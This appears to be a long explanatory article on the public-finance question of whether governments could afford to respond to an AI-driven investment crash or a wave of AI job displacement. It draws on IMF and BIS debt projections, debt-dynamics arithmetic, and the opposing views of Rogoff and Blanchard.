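# Could governments afford to respond to a severe economic shock caused by AI?

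## What it means for a state to backstop an economic shock

A backstop is a government's promise or action to absorb losses that households, firms or banks cannot bear. Governments provide it by spending, lending, guaranteeing other people's debts or accepting lower tax receipts. Many did all of this after the 2008 financial crisis and again during the Covid-19 pandemic. Public debt in many economies is now near its highest since the Second World War, according to *High public debt and shifting financial markets* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank owned by central banks. Artificial intelligence (AI) could force governments to provide a backstop again if investors turn out to have paid far too much for the technology, or if it takes over so much work that jobs and wages disappear quickly.

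The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032. That is about 3.6% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year, according to *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* ("The IMF plays out three endings to the AI boom"), a 2026 article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

### Forms of support, gross and net

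In the most visible kind of backstop, rescue lending, the state lends to a bank or firm that cannot raise money elsewhere, buys its shares, or guarantees its debts. A guarantee is a contingent liability, a cost the state bears only if something goes wrong. Such a liability can exist without a contract. For example, creditors of a very large bank may expect a rescue that the government has never promised.

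Stimulus is extra spending or a tax cut that a government decides on in response to a shock, to keep people buying and firms hiring. Income support replaces wages that people have lost. Part of it comes through automatic stabilisers, which are taxes and benefits, such as unemployment insurance, that cushion a downturn without a new law.

The remaining form of support is easy to overlook because no one announces it. When incomes, profits and share prices fall, tax receipts fall too, and a government that neither raises tax rates nor cuts spending to close the gap supports the economy by the amount of the lost revenue. The BIS's account of the years after 2008 emphasises this loss of revenue, along with the higher spending caused by the long recession and the large stimulus programmes that governments added.

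Headlines usually give the gross figure for a rescue, the total that a government has lent, invested or promised. The net cost is what remains after borrowers repay, the state sells its shares and most guarantees expire unused. Suppose a government lends banks 4% of GDP and guarantees another 10%, for gross support of 14%. If the banks repay three quarters of the loans and the state pays out on a tenth of the guarantees, the net cost is 2% of GDP, before interest and fees.

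Public accounts follow neither number exactly. Under the definition used in the IMF's projection tool, a guarantee counts as public debt only when someone calls on it (Acosta-Ormaechea and Martinez, *A Guide and Tool for Projecting Public Debt and Fiscal Adjustment Paths*, 2021). Malta's fiscal council explains that buying shares raises gross debt immediately but not the deficit, and that selling them later reduces the debt (MFAC, *Snow ball effects and stock flow adjustments*, 2024). In the example, recorded debt first rises by 4% of GDP and eventually settles 2% of GDP above where it started.

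The gross figure still matters, because the government has to raise the cash before it gets any of it back. The distinction between gross and net cost applies only to rescue lending. Nobody repays unemployment benefit, and the state does not later collect the taxes it missed in a recession, though a faster recovery may increase revenue from other taxes.

### Three ways AI could cause the shock

A crash here means a sharp fall in the value of AI-related shares and loans that spreads to the wider economy. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, the IMF's managing director, Georgieva (2026), describes how it could spread. The largest cloud-computing companies invest in AI laboratories, which spend the money on computing capacity from those same companies. Borrowing now also funds much of the construction, and the cloud companies' share of new investment-grade bonds rose from under 1% to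 10% within two years. Disappointing revenue at the laboratories would therefore hurt share prices, bondholders and chip makers' orders at about the same time.

A stock market fall would affect households through their savings. The US stock market was worth 226% of annual output at the start of 2026, compared with 132% in 2001, according to the IMF's *global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026), so even a modest fall could cut consumption noticeably. The IMF calculated there that a moderate correction would lower global growth by 0.4% relative to its baseline. A harsher bust in its October 2026 scenarios takes up to 1.3 percentage points off global growth in 2028. 凤凰网 reports that in this scenario American investment drops, Asian exports suffer and the dollar weakens. The IMF presents the scenario as an illustration and has not said how likely it is.

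Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt and regulate AI* that the building boom is currently helping to push prices up, so inflation would probably ease in a crash. A central bank could then cut its interest rate if it had monetary space, meaning room to ease policy without losing control of inflation. A falling currency would reduce that room by making imports more expensive.

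A displacement shock is a rapid loss of jobs or wages because AI does the work, and it may happen while the economy as a whole is growing fast. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, examine four scenarios for the United States. The most extreme, as they summarise it in *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* (World Commerce Review), combines faster growth with major permanent job loss, and all the income gains go to the owners of capital. The labour share, which is the part of national income paid to workers, therefore falls while national income rises.

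Tax systems generally take less from capital than from labour, so a shift from wages to profits could reduce US federal revenue even as output rises, according to a Yale Budget Lab study reported by Fortune (2026). Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, expect higher corporate taxes to make up only part of the loss, because capital can move abroad and countries compete to attract it. Countries that mostly buy AI services from abroad would have the smallest profits to tax. Windfall Trust, in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, also expects the effect on revenue to differ widely between rich countries, depending on how each one raises its money.

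Prices and interest rates are harder to predict in this case. Barhoumi and colleagues summarise an IMF workshop at which around 50 participants discussed a slow and a fast spread of AI over five years. In both scenarios, automation increased what the economy could supply, investment rose, and people who had lost their jobs bought less. Participants could not say what the net effect on prices would be. Real interest rates (rates after inflation) might rise before the productivity gains arrive if investors expect very fast growth, though Barhoumi and colleagues add that current rates show little sign of this expectation. These findings are structured expert opinion, which is much more useful for identifying mechanisms than for estimating the size of their effects.

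The two shocks can also arrive together. AI might do everything its developers hope and still be a bad investment, because firms built too many data centres or because competition pushed the price of AI services down to cost. The IMF's bust scenario can start either with AI that falls short of expectations or with AI companies' profits falling short. Barhoumi and colleagues describe related strains, including debt-financed equipment that soon becomes obsolete and workers who lose their jobs and then default on their loans. Meanwhile, the productivity gains go largely to new firms, which do not owe the old debts.

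This combination may be the worst of the three cases for tax revenue. A displacement shock alone leaves large profits to tax. If competition has removed those profits, much of the benefit reaches customers as cheaper services, and ordinary taxes collect little from a price cut.

| Case | Growth | Inflation | Interest rates | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash: AI disappoints | Falls quickly | Probably falls, unless the currency drops | Central bank cuts; government borrowing costs fall too if lenders stay confident | Falls, especially from profits and capital gains |
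| Displacement shock: AI succeeds | Rises, with weak household spending | Unclear | Real rates may rise early | Wage taxes fall; capital taxes make up part of the gap |
| Both: AI succeeds, investors lose | Falls at first, may then recover strongly | Unclear, probably down at first | Central bank cuts; long-term rates unclear | Falls from wages, profits and capital gains together |

The last row is the least certain, since it joins forces that pull in opposite directions.

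### How a shock changes public debt

Economists compare a government's debt with GDP because GDP indicates the income the state can draw on to pay it. Two other quantities largely determine how the ratio of debt to GDP changes. The first is the primary balance, which is government revenue minus spending, excluding interest on debt. When it is negative, the state has a primary deficit. The second is r minus g, the average interest rate on public debt minus the growth rate of the economy, with either both rates adjusted for inflation or neither.

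Over a year, interest multiplies the existing debt by (1 + r), while growth multiplies GDP by (1 + g). Dividing the new debt by the new GDP and subtracting the old debt-to-GDP ratio gives the first term of the equation below, which CORE Econ's *Public debt* derives in full. The last term covers transactions outside the ordinary budget, which Acosta-Ormaechea and Martinez call "other net debt-creating flows".

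change in debt ratio = ((r − g) / (1 + g)) × debt ratio − primary balance + one-off rescue costs

Take a country with debt at 100% of GDP. In a normal year r and g are both 4%, counting inflation, and the primary deficit is 3% of GDP. The first term is zero, so debt rises by 3 points, to 103%. Now give the same country a crisis year instead. Growth is zero, the primary deficit widens to 8%, and rescues cost 4%:

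((0.04 − 0) / 1) × 100 + 8 + 4 = 16

Debt rises to 116% of GDP, 13 points higher than in the normal year. The rescue accounts for only 4 of those points. Lost growth adds another 4, and the wider deficit, which includes stimulus, income support and lost revenue, adds 5. Even if the state recovered all its rescue money, debt would still be about 12 points higher than before the crisis, not counting the interest paid in the meantime.

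Interest adds to this later. The r in the equation is the average rate on all outstanding bonds. Most of those bonds carry rates agreed years ago, so a rise in market rates raises r only as old bonds fall due and the government replaces them. If debt is 100% of GDP and a seventh of it falls due each year, a rise of one percentage point costs about 0.14% of GDP in the first year and 1% a year once the government has refinanced everything. On debt of 116%, the eventual cost is 1.16% a year. If the government borrowed to cover the extra interest for a decade, with growth at 4% and the primary budget otherwise in balance, that one point would lift the debt ratio from 100% to about 110%.

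To stop the ratio rising, a government has to run a primary balance equal to the first term. This is why Rodrigo Valdes, the IMF's head of fiscal affairs, says in Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026) that higher interest calls for "a bigger primary result, just to stabilize debt". The country in the example, with debt at 116%, r at 5% and growth back at 4%, would need a primary surplus of about 1.1% of GDP. Starting from a normal deficit of 3%, it would have to tighten by roughly 4% of GDP.

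A displacement shock would affect the same equation differently. If AI raised g to 6% while r stayed at 4%, the first term would take 1.9 points off the debt ratio each year, and the state could run a primary deficit of that size indefinitely without the ratio rising. If r rose along with g, this benefit would disappear. A crash may be over in a year or two, but people whose occupations have disappeared may need support for much longer. An extra deficit of 3% of GDP each year for ten years, with r equal to g, would add 30 points to the debt ratio, nearly twice as much as the crisis year did.

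Inflation raises GDP in money terms and so shrinks the debt ratio, but lenders who expect it ask for higher interest. As CORE Econ notes, only unexpected inflation reduces the debt burden, unless the government holds interest rates down by regulation.

### Why no single debt ratio marks the limit

The limit on government borrowing depends on fiscal space, the room a government has to borrow and spend more without losing lenders' confidence or having to reverse course. The equation does not give this limit. Governments fear losing market access, which is the ability to sell new bonds to private lenders at a rate they can afford.

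In a simple BIS model, this room has no fixed size because the interest rate rises with government debt, and rises faster when banks and funds are less able to take on more bonds. Since the higher rate applies to a larger debt, the primary surplus needed to keep the debt ratio steady includes a term that grows with the square of that ratio. Suppose the interest rate would equal the growth rate if debt were zero, and each 100% of GDP of debt adds two percentage points to the interest rate. Debt of 100% of GDP then requires a primary surplus of 2% of GDP, and debt of 150% requires 4.5%. If financial turmoil doubles that effect to four points, the government with debt of 100% needs a surplus of 4%, even though it has borrowed nothing more. The model defines fiscal space as the gap between the level at which debt would settle and the level beyond which the government would not run a large enough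 surplus to stabilize it. Turmoil narrows this gap by raising the first level and lowering the second.

In Britain in 2022, government bond prices fell after a budget announcement. The BIS cites estimates that roughly half of the fall came from forced sales by funds that served pension schemes, rather than from investors' reaction to the budget itself. An AI crash that weakened banks and hedge funds could likewise reduce how much a government could borrow just when it wanted to borrow.

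Countries with the same debt ratio can differ in other warning signs. According to the BIS, these include short maturities, large sums to refinance, debt in foreign currency and dependence on foreign lenders. The BIS finds r minus g a poor predictor because debt crises have often struck when it was low or negative, and it tends to rise only shortly beforehand. The IMF deals with the uncertainty by publishing a range. Its debt-at-risk measure estimates how high public debt could go in a bad but plausible case. In April 2026, the IMF (2026) put the global figure three years ahead near 117% of GDP, some 20 percentage points above its median projection.

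A central bank can buy government bonds when private lenders will not. If it keeps setting policy to make government borrowing affordable instead of to control inflation, which economists call fiscal dominance, citizens may pay for the backstop through rising prices even if the state never misses a payment.

Economists and officials hold three broad views on how close governments already are to these limits. The first is that government debt is already so high that a large new backstop would drive up interest rates or force early cuts. The second is that a state borrowing in its own currency can always make the payments, and that its constraint is inflation. The third is that AI itself will speed up growth, raising revenue and GDP enough to cover the cost of the response.

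## The view that high debt has used up governments' room

IMF officials, BIS economists and Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard professor and former IMF chief economist, argue that a government entering a crisis with high debt can do less in response. It can still borrow, but more of its revenue already goes on interest, and if nervous lenders force it to cut spending early, the cuts deepen the slump. On this view, governments used much of their room to respond during the 2008 crisis and the pandemic and have not regained it.

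### Debt that rises in a crisis and stays up

Global public debt was just under 94% of GDP in 2025. The IMF's *Fiscal Policy under Pressure* (2026), the April edition of its twice-yearly *Fiscal Monitor*, projects that it will reach 100% in 2029, a year earlier than the IMF projected in April 2025. The October update barely changed that date. Dabla-Norris and Valdes (2026), in *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes*, expect debt to pass 100% of GDP by 2030. But Valdes said in October that budget results for 2026 were worse than the IMF had expected six months earlier, according to AsiaOne's *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation* (2026).

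The world figure averages very different paths. The table gives the IMF's April figures for gross government debt as a percentage of GDP.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 | 2031 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 82.1 | 97.4 | 89.2 | 93.9 | 102.3 |
| United States | 108.8 | 132.6 | 119.1 | 123.9 | 142.1 |
| Other advanced economies | 95.5 | 110.0 | 99.0 | 95.3 | 93.4 |
| Japan | 206.3 | 228.8 | 227.8 | 206.5 | 192.8 |
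| Germany | 58.7 | 68.0 | 64.4 | 62.9 | 73.7 |
| China | 59.8 | 70.1 | 77.3 | 99.2 | 126.8 |
| Low-income developing countries | 38.5 | 45.5 | 46.2 | 48.2 | 44.0 |

The first row shows what economists call a ratchet. In a crisis the deficit widens, GDP falls and the debt ratio jumps. Afterwards the government withdraws its emergency measures but does not run the surpluses that would bring the ratio back down, so the next crisis starts from a higher level. World debt rose by 15 points of GDP in 2020, fell by about half that amount over the next two years as output rebounded, and then began to climb again. In the earlier example, one crisis raised the country's debt from 100% to 116% of GDP. A second identical crisis would raise it to nearly 133%.

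Rogoff (2025), in *America's Coming Crash*, writes that US debt has climbed "from one plateau to the next" through wars, recessions, financial crises and a pandemic. The IMF argued in a spring 2026 release carried by TheNewsMarket that most members of the G20 group of large economies have higher debts than 20 years ago because governments neglected to cut deficits when conditions allowed.

But the ratchet depends on political choices, and some governments have reversed it. Advanced economies other than the United States had together returned to their 2019 debt ratio by 2025. Spain's debt fell from 119% of GDP in 2020 to 100% in 2025. In the median country, average debt rises from 47.6% of GDP in 2014–19 to 53.3% in 2024–29, while the average weighted by size of economy rises from 79.8% to 96.2%. Most of the gap between the median and weighted figures comes from the very largest economies.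 The IMF raised its debt projection for China by nearly 11 percentage points within a year, largely because it changed its data on the companies through which Chinese local governments borrow.

The United States is the clearest case of debt rising without a crisis. The IMF expects American deficits of 7% to 8% of GDP every year to 2031, which would be unprecedented in peacetime for an economy running near capacity. The usual American measure of debt, federal debt held by the public, is lower than broader measures because it excludes state and local borrowing and what federal accounts owe one another. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects that this measure will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056, or about 2.5 points a year. In *How will unsustainable US debt end?*, Frankel (2025) calls such an ever-rising path the definition of unsustainability.

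The IMF's projection for the United States may already be too low, because its staff assumed in April that long-term interest rates would not rise, and rates have risen since.

### How far debt could go in a bad case

The IMF's debt-at-risk estimate comes from data on 49 countries that owe more than 90% of the world's public debt. IMF staff estimate how economic, financial and political conditions have related to debt three years later, then take the level that debt would have a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding. The April estimate of about 117% for 2028 is only 0.6 points higher than the one from April 2025. A long and severe war in the Middle East would add 4 points to the estimate, and more than 6 in emerging and developing economies.

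A year earlier, Vitor Gaspar, who then ran the IMF's fiscal department, gave a related figure for global public debt of 123% of GDP by the end of the decade in an "adverse, but plausible scenario". The record is 132%, from just after the Second World War. Gaspar considered financial turmoil, which would include an AI crash, the most worrying way that scenario could come about, according to Reuters' *IMF sounds alarm about high global public debt* (2025). The method is less suited to mass displacement of workers, since the past data contain no episode of it. The favourable end of the distribution is 85% of GDP, and the IMF says early productivity gains from AI could improve on its baseline, provided that real interest rates do not rise much in response.

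### A margin that has disappeared

The IMF measures the room in annual budgets with the fiscal gap, which is the primary balance minus the primary balance that would hold the debt ratio steady. If debt is 100% of GDP, the average interest rate is 3% and the economy grows by 5%, a primary deficit of 1.9% of GDP keeps the ratio constant. A government with a primary deficit of 1% then has a gap of +0.9, and its debt ratio falls. If the primary deficit is 3%, the gap is −1.1 and the ratio rises.

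For the world as a whole, the gap averaged 1.2% of GDP in 2014–19, which means governments could together have run deficits that much larger every year without raising the debt ratio through their budgets. The IMF's April estimate for 2024–29 is 0.1%, so that margin has almost gone. Higher spending and weaker revenue account for almost all of the change, while the effects of interest and growth roughly cancelled out. Germany's gap fell from 3.6% to −1.5% after it loosened its constitutional limit on borrowing to pay for investment and other priorities. Japan's rose from about zero to 4% because of higher revenue and inflation. The gap improved in slightly more than half of all countries.

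The IMF projects that the world's debt ratio will rise by 8 points by 2031, even though a fiscal gap near zero should mean stable debt. The gap does not capture this rise because it leaves out transactions outside the ordinary budget, such as bank rescues. Between 2025 and 2031, primary deficits add 11.3 points to the ratio and interest adds 18.8, while real growth removes 14.3 and inflation 15.5, so these four nearly balance. Transactions outside the ordinary budget then add 8.2 points, even though the projection includes no AI rescue.

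By October the gap had turned negative. Dabla-Norris and Valdes put the global primary deficit at about 3.3% of GDP in 2026, above the 2.6% that would stabilise debt, and they expect governments to need a further adjustment of similar size later. The April report had put the deficit at 2.2%. The estimate rose by more than a percentage point in six months, and a change in coverage or method may explain part of such a large increase, so the direction is more reliable than the amount.

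### Interest bills and yields

Debt rose between the financial crisis and the pandemic, but interest rates fell, so interest payments stayed at about the same share of budgets. The IMF's October 2025 *Fiscal Monitor* uses this to explain why the same debt is now a greater burden. Interest payments have since risen from 2% to nearly 3% of world GDP in four years. Rogoff argues in *The Failure of Anti-Austerity Populism* (2025) that the return of inflation and higher interest rates disproved the idea, popular after 2008, that governments could borrow freely without long-term consequences.

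Governments' interest bills will keep growing even if market rates stay where they are, because governments are still replacing old low-interest bonds with new ones at higher rates. Dabla-Norris and Valdes project that the average interest rate governments pay will rise from 2.3% in 2021 to 3.7% in 2031. At the debt levels in the table, that would raise the world's interest bill from about 2.1% of GDP to about 3.8%.

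US interest payments are projected to double from 2.8% of GDP before the pandemic to 5.7% in 2031, roughly what the country is expected to spend on Social Security, its public pension scheme. AsiaOne gives 5.3% for the same projection, and the IMF's April figure was just under 5%. Low-income countries have much smaller debts but also collect much less tax. Interest takes more than 15% of their tax revenue, up from about 9% in 2011–19.

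New borrowing has also become more expensive. A bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current market price, which is roughly the interest rate the government would pay on new borrowing. The average ten-year yield in the G7 countries rose by more than one percentage point between February and September 2026, to its highest in nearly two decades. The IMF adds that in some countries the interest rate on debt now exceeds expected growth, so r minus g is now positive.

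Higher yields also raise governments' interest costs faster than they used to, because governments have borrowed for shorter periods to save on interest. Nearly 30% of the debt of the G7 countries and Spain falls due within a year. If a government's debt is 100% of GDP and 30% of it falls due within a year, a one-point rise in rates costs about 0.3% of GDP in the first year, twice as much as if a seventh fell due.

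IMF research published in October found that government budgets and debt worsen more after a rise in central bank rates when debt is already high. This is partly because the higher rate applies to a larger sum. The research also found that high debt makes market rates react more strongly to news about public finances. In the United States, the interest rates investors expect far in the future have become more sensitive to projected government debt.

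This second effect matters more for a backstop. A large rescue or stimulus is itself news about public finances, so a heavily indebted government could raise its own borrowing costs by announcing one. The BIS's warnings about forced selling by leveraged bond funds support this concern.

The finding about central bank rates is less of a concern for a government facing a crash, because if inflation eases and the central bank cuts rates, short-term debt becomes cheaper as quickly as it became expensive. The danger is greater in a displacement shock that pushes real interest rates up early, or in a crash while energy prices are keeping inflation high.

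### Other claims on the same budgets

An AI backstop would have to compete with spending that governments have already promised or can hardly avoid. Ageing populations raise the cost of pensions and health care every year, and climate change requires investment. Sixteen European Union countries have used a clause that lets them exceed agreed spending limits to pay for defence, which the IMF regards as among the hardest spending to cut once a government has raised it. The United States has also made most of its 2017 tax cuts permanent, in a law that the CBO expects to widen the primary deficit by more than half a percent of GDP a year.

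The energy shock of 2026 came on top of this. War in the Middle East disrupted about a fifth of the world's oil supply, and governments responded with subsidies and tax cuts worth around 0.5% of GDP on average. Valdes told Xinhua that the cost could reach 1% to 1.5% of GDP if governments fully shielded consumers from higher prices. These measures are also backstops, and they use some of the room governments would need to respond to an AI shock. In the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor Report Annual Meetings, 2026* (2026), Valdes asks governments to keep such support targeted and temporary and to act "before markets force an adjustment which is more painful".

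Temporary energy support is easier to reverse than other pressures on the budget. A government can end a fuel subsidy when oil becomes cheaper, but an older population will still need pensions during an AI crash. China has primary deficits of 6% to 7% of GDP even without a deep slump, and the IMF warns that this could reduce its capacity to respond to future shocks.

### Rogoff's case against borrowing on the promise of AI

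Rogoff argues in *Will AI pay off the West's debts?* (2025) that it would be reckless for governments to borrow more now because they expect AI to make countries much richer and future taxpayers better able to repay the debt.

Rogoff expects AI to raise growth eventually, but lists obstacles that could delay it, including electricity supply, disputes over intellectual property and a shortage of skilled workers. The largest is political resistance from hundreds of millions of displaced white-collar workers, and Rogoff thinks unrest is almost certain. AI could also start an arms race and make wars more common, which would drain budgets.

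Rogoff argues that even if AI greatly raised national income, tax revenue would not rise equally, because income would shift from labour to capital. Capital is harder to tax, both because it is mobile and because its relatively few owners have political power. Rogoff thinks share prices are high because companies expect to spend less on wages, so a stock market boom is poor evidence of an equal boom in national income. This point is stronger than the list of obstacles, since it would hold even if AI spread faster than Rogoff expects. However, it depends on tax law, which governments can change.

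Borrowing early against growth that may not come is also riskier than waiting. In the earlier example, with growth of 6% and interest at 4%, a government with debt at 100% of GDP could run a primary deficit of 1.9% of GDP without raising its debt ratio. If it adopts that budget in advance and growth stays at 4%, the ratio rises by 19 points in ten years, and the government enters any later shock with that much more debt. If it waits and the growth does arrive, it has given up some useful spending but can still borrow then.

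Rogoff's essay argues against borrowing in advance, but leaves open whether a government should borrow heavily once an AI shock has happened. A later essay, *Will AI solve wealthy countries’ debt woes?*, suggests that many will. Rogoff thinks AI is more likely to worsen deficits before it improves them, because politicians facing disruption across society will not be thinking about fiscal prudence. He also predicted another large inflation in the United States within five to seven years, which would reduce the debt burden, according to Conversable Economist's *Interview with Kenneth Rogoff* (2025).

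### Georgieva's warning of October 2026

Before the IMF's annual meetings, its chief, Kristalina Georgieva, linked debt to both the energy shock and AI. The war had reduced the supply of energy and the AI boom had increased demand for almost everything that goes into data centres, and both were raising prices, as AsiaOne's *IMF chief warns energy shock, growing debt and AI risks* (2026) reports. Higher inflation keeps central bank rates and bond yields up. Ten-year yields had reached their highest since 2007 in the United States, 2009 in Germany and 1996 in Japan.

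The AI boom is therefore already making public debt more expensive to carry, before any bust. If AI companies then earned less than expected, their borrowing and the large foreign holdings of American shares could turn the disappointment into "a far-reaching shock", Georgieva said in the speech, which ABC News' *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt* (2026) also covers. A week later, she told the IMF's governors that the ability to manoeuvre was "impaired by a heavy load of public debt", according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026).

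Georgieva called advanced economies, above all the United States, the worst offenders. She asked them for credible plans to reduce deficits over several years, in some cases starting at once, and supported recent interest rate rises in the United States, the euro area and Japan. IMF research suggests that AI could add half a percentage point to annual world growth, but IANS's *IMF warns of AI, energy and debt crosscurrents* (2026) reports that Georgieva told governments not to count on such gains to avoid hard decisions.

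A crash would partly undo the combination she describes. Dabla-Norris and Valdes attribute the rise in yields to oil, inflation, investment demand and expected growth from AI, as well as to debt. If investors lost faith in AI, investment demand and expected growth would fall, and yields probably would too, though high oil prices and high debt would remain.

### Warnings about risk, without a limit

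The strongest objection to this view is that its evidence shows rising risk but not where the limit is. Debt-at-risk estimates how high debt might go, not how much lenders would finance. The fiscal gap measures whether debt is rising, but a government can let its debt rise for a few years in an emergency if it can stabilise it later. Japan still sells its bonds with gross debt above 200% of GDP, so no single debt ratio is the limit for every country. This does not prove that other countries could borrow as much, because much of Japan's debt is long-term and its government also holds large financial assets.

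Earlier work made 90% of GDP famous as a danger line for debt, but Rogoff (2025), in *The Perils of Economic Centrism in a Polarized World*, agrees that it was never a threshold at which growth suddenly collapses. That work found that very high debt tends to coincide with slower growth. This doesn't show how much the debt slows growth, since weak growth also raises debt. Rogoff also acknowledges that creditors "showed no signs of debt fatigue" as American debt climbed through successive emergencies.

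The IMF's advice is also about what to do before a crisis. Valdes sees no general need for extra fiscal support now, and a government that followed this advice would save its fiscal room for a shock such as an AI crash. Someone can accept every figure in the *Fiscal Monitor* and still want a large backstop in such a crash.

Rogoff and the IMF answer that a government may not be able to find its limit safely, because lenders' doubts can be self-fulfilling. If enough lenders refuse to refinance a government's bonds, it may be unable to pay, even if it could have paid had they kept lending. High debt may also restrain a government well before that point by making its own leaders cautious. Christina and David Romer have examined this possibility in the record of past financial crises.

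## The view that states which borrow in their own currency can still pay

If lenders refuse to refinance a government's debt, it has to default only if it runs out of the currency it owes. The United States, Britain and Japan owe almost all their debt in currencies that their own central banks create, so they never have to run out. Members of the euro area lack this protection because none of them controls the central bank they share. Economists who make this argument accept that public debt is high but deny that the debt ratio determines how much a government can spend.

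People who hold this view say government spending is limited by inflation, which rises if the government and everyone else try to buy more than the economy can produce. They also see politics as a limit. In September 2008, for example, the US House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion bank rescue, although federal debt was much lower than it is now and investors were eager to lend. Share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later.

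### Rolling debt over without higher taxes

The best-known form of the argument is *Public Debt and Low Interest Rates* (2019), a lecture by Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF. Blanchard pointed out that investors expected the interest rate on safe US debt to stay below the growth rate for a long time, and that this had been the historical norm. Since 1950 the US economy had grown by about 6.3% a year before adjusting for inflation, while ten-year government bonds had paid about 5.6%.

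When the interest rate on its debt is below the economy's growth rate, a government can borrow for an emergency, borrow again to pay the interest, and never raise taxes to pay for it. Suppose it borrows 10% of GDP to respond to a crash. If the interest rate is 3% and the growth rate is 4%, that debt shrinks to 7.5% of GDP after 30 years, even though the government has repaid none of it. If the interest rate is 5% instead, the debt grows to 13.3% of GDP.

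Blanchard's reasoning supports a temporary backstop, financed by a single burst of borrowing, far more strongly than it supports lasting deficits like those the United States already runs. Even with the same favourable rates, a permanent primary deficit of 3% of GDP would push the debt ratio up until it settled at about 312%, and lenders would be unlikely to keep charging 3% as debt rose.

Blanchard accepted that public debt has another drawback, because savings that go into government bonds do not finance private investment. But he argued in the lecture that a low safe interest rate is a sign that investment earns little after allowing for risk, so the economy loses little when there is less of it. This was easier to believe in 2019 than during a boom in which data centres compete for the same savings, though a crash would make it plausible again.

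Blanchard called the argument about self-fulfilling panics "very relevant" but thought it did not straightforwardly imply how much debt a country should have. According to The Fiscal Times, he wanted the audience to conclude only that debt "might not be so bad", not that it was good.

Blanchard's 2023 book, *Fiscal Policy under Low Interest Rates*, turned this into advice. The government should run deficits to support output when private demand is so weak that the central bank cannot cut its rate far enough, and reduce its debt when demand is strong. Blanchard proposed replacing a fixed debt ceiling with an estimate, for each country, of how likely its debt is to grow without end, given the uncertainty about interest rates, growth and future budgets. Blanchard also expected low rates to return once central banks had beaten inflation.

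### What r minus g is now

Low rates have not returned. The ten-year US yield fell below 0.50% in 2020, was 3.97% just before the war with Iran began in February 2026, and reached nearly 5.18% in September, according to ABC News' *Why bond yields are rising and why everyone should care* (2026). Inflation explains part of the rise, but Xinhua reported in October that the IMF also finds real rates on government debt are above their pre-pandemic levels.

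In April the IMF still judged that, for the world as a whole, the interest rate on government debt (r) was slightly below the rate of economic growth (g). The rough calculation below separates existing government debt from what governments would borrow today. It assumes inflation of 2% and real growth of 2% in the United States, 1.5% in Britain, 1.2% in the euro area and 0.5% in Japan.

| Percent | Average rate on existing debt | Ten-year yield | Assumed growth | r minus g, existing debt | r minus g, new debt |
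|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.3 | 5.0 | 4.0 | −0.7 | +1.0 |
| United Kingdom | about 3.5 | 4.8 (April) | 3.5 | about 0 | +1.3 |
| Euro area (German yield) | about 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 | about −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Japan | about 1 | 2.6 | 2.5 | about −1.5 | +0.1 |

The German yield understates borrowing rates in the euro area, since France and Italy pay more. Where inflation is above 2%, growth in money terms is faster than the table assumes, which makes this year's r minus g lower. Even so, Blanchard's condition holds mainly because governments are still paying the lower interest rates at which they borrowed in the past. A backstop would depend on rates in the years after the shock. A crash would probably lower both r and g, and the argument would hold then only if r fell more than g and stayed low.

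### Interest cost instead of the debt ratio

Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, noted that projected US debt went from extremely low to extremely high by historical standards between 2000 and early 2020. Yet over the same period, the yield on ten-year inflation-protected bonds fell by more than four percentage points. In *A Reconsideration of Fiscal Policy in the Era of Low Interest Rates*, Furman and Summers (2020) concluded that the debt ratio was a poor guide because it compares a sum that the state can repay over decades with the income of a single year.

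They preferred to look at real interest payments, meaning interest minus the amount by which inflation reduces the value of the debt. They saw little reason to worry as long as these payments stayed below about 2% of GDP and were not rising quickly.

The United States passes this test today. Net interest reached $1.05 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year (Ma, 2026, *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day*), or about a fifth of federal revenue and 3.3% of GDP. Federal debt is now roughly equal to GDP (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *National Debt Surpasses 100% of GDP*), so 2% inflation reduces the debt's real value by about 2% of GDP. That leaves a real interest cost of about 1.3% of GDP.

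If the government refinanced all of this debt at 5%, the real interest cost would be 3% of GDP, well above the paper's threshold. A backstop that added 16% of GDP to the debt would raise that cost to about 3.5%. But the cost can fall just as much in a slump, and at a real rate of 1%, it would be 1.2% of GDP even on the enlarged debt.

### What governments borrowed in 2008–09 and 2020–21

The best evidence for this view is that governments with quite different levels of debt borrowed very large sums in two crises, and lenders bought the bonds. The figures in the table are percentages of GDP. Those for 2007 and 2009 are rounded from earlier IMF data, and the rest come from the IMF's April report.

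| | Gross debt 2007 | Deficit 2009 | Gross debt 2019 | Deficit 2020 | Deficit 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 65 | 13 | 108.8 | 14.1 | 11.5 |
| United Kingdom | 43 | 10 | 84.9 | 12.9 | 7.5 |
| Euro area | 66 | 6 | 83.3 | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| Japan | 175 (older, higher measure) | 10 | 206.3 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

In 2009, new stimulus measures amounted to only about 2% of GDP in the United States and Japan and about 1.5% in Britain. Lost tax revenue and automatic stabilisers accounted for much of the rest of the deficits. The American stimulus law, worth $787 billion over several years, combined tax cuts with spending on benefits, infrastructure and aid to state governments. Britain cut its sales tax for 13 months and bought large stakes in two banks. Euro-area governments relied more on their existing benefit systems.

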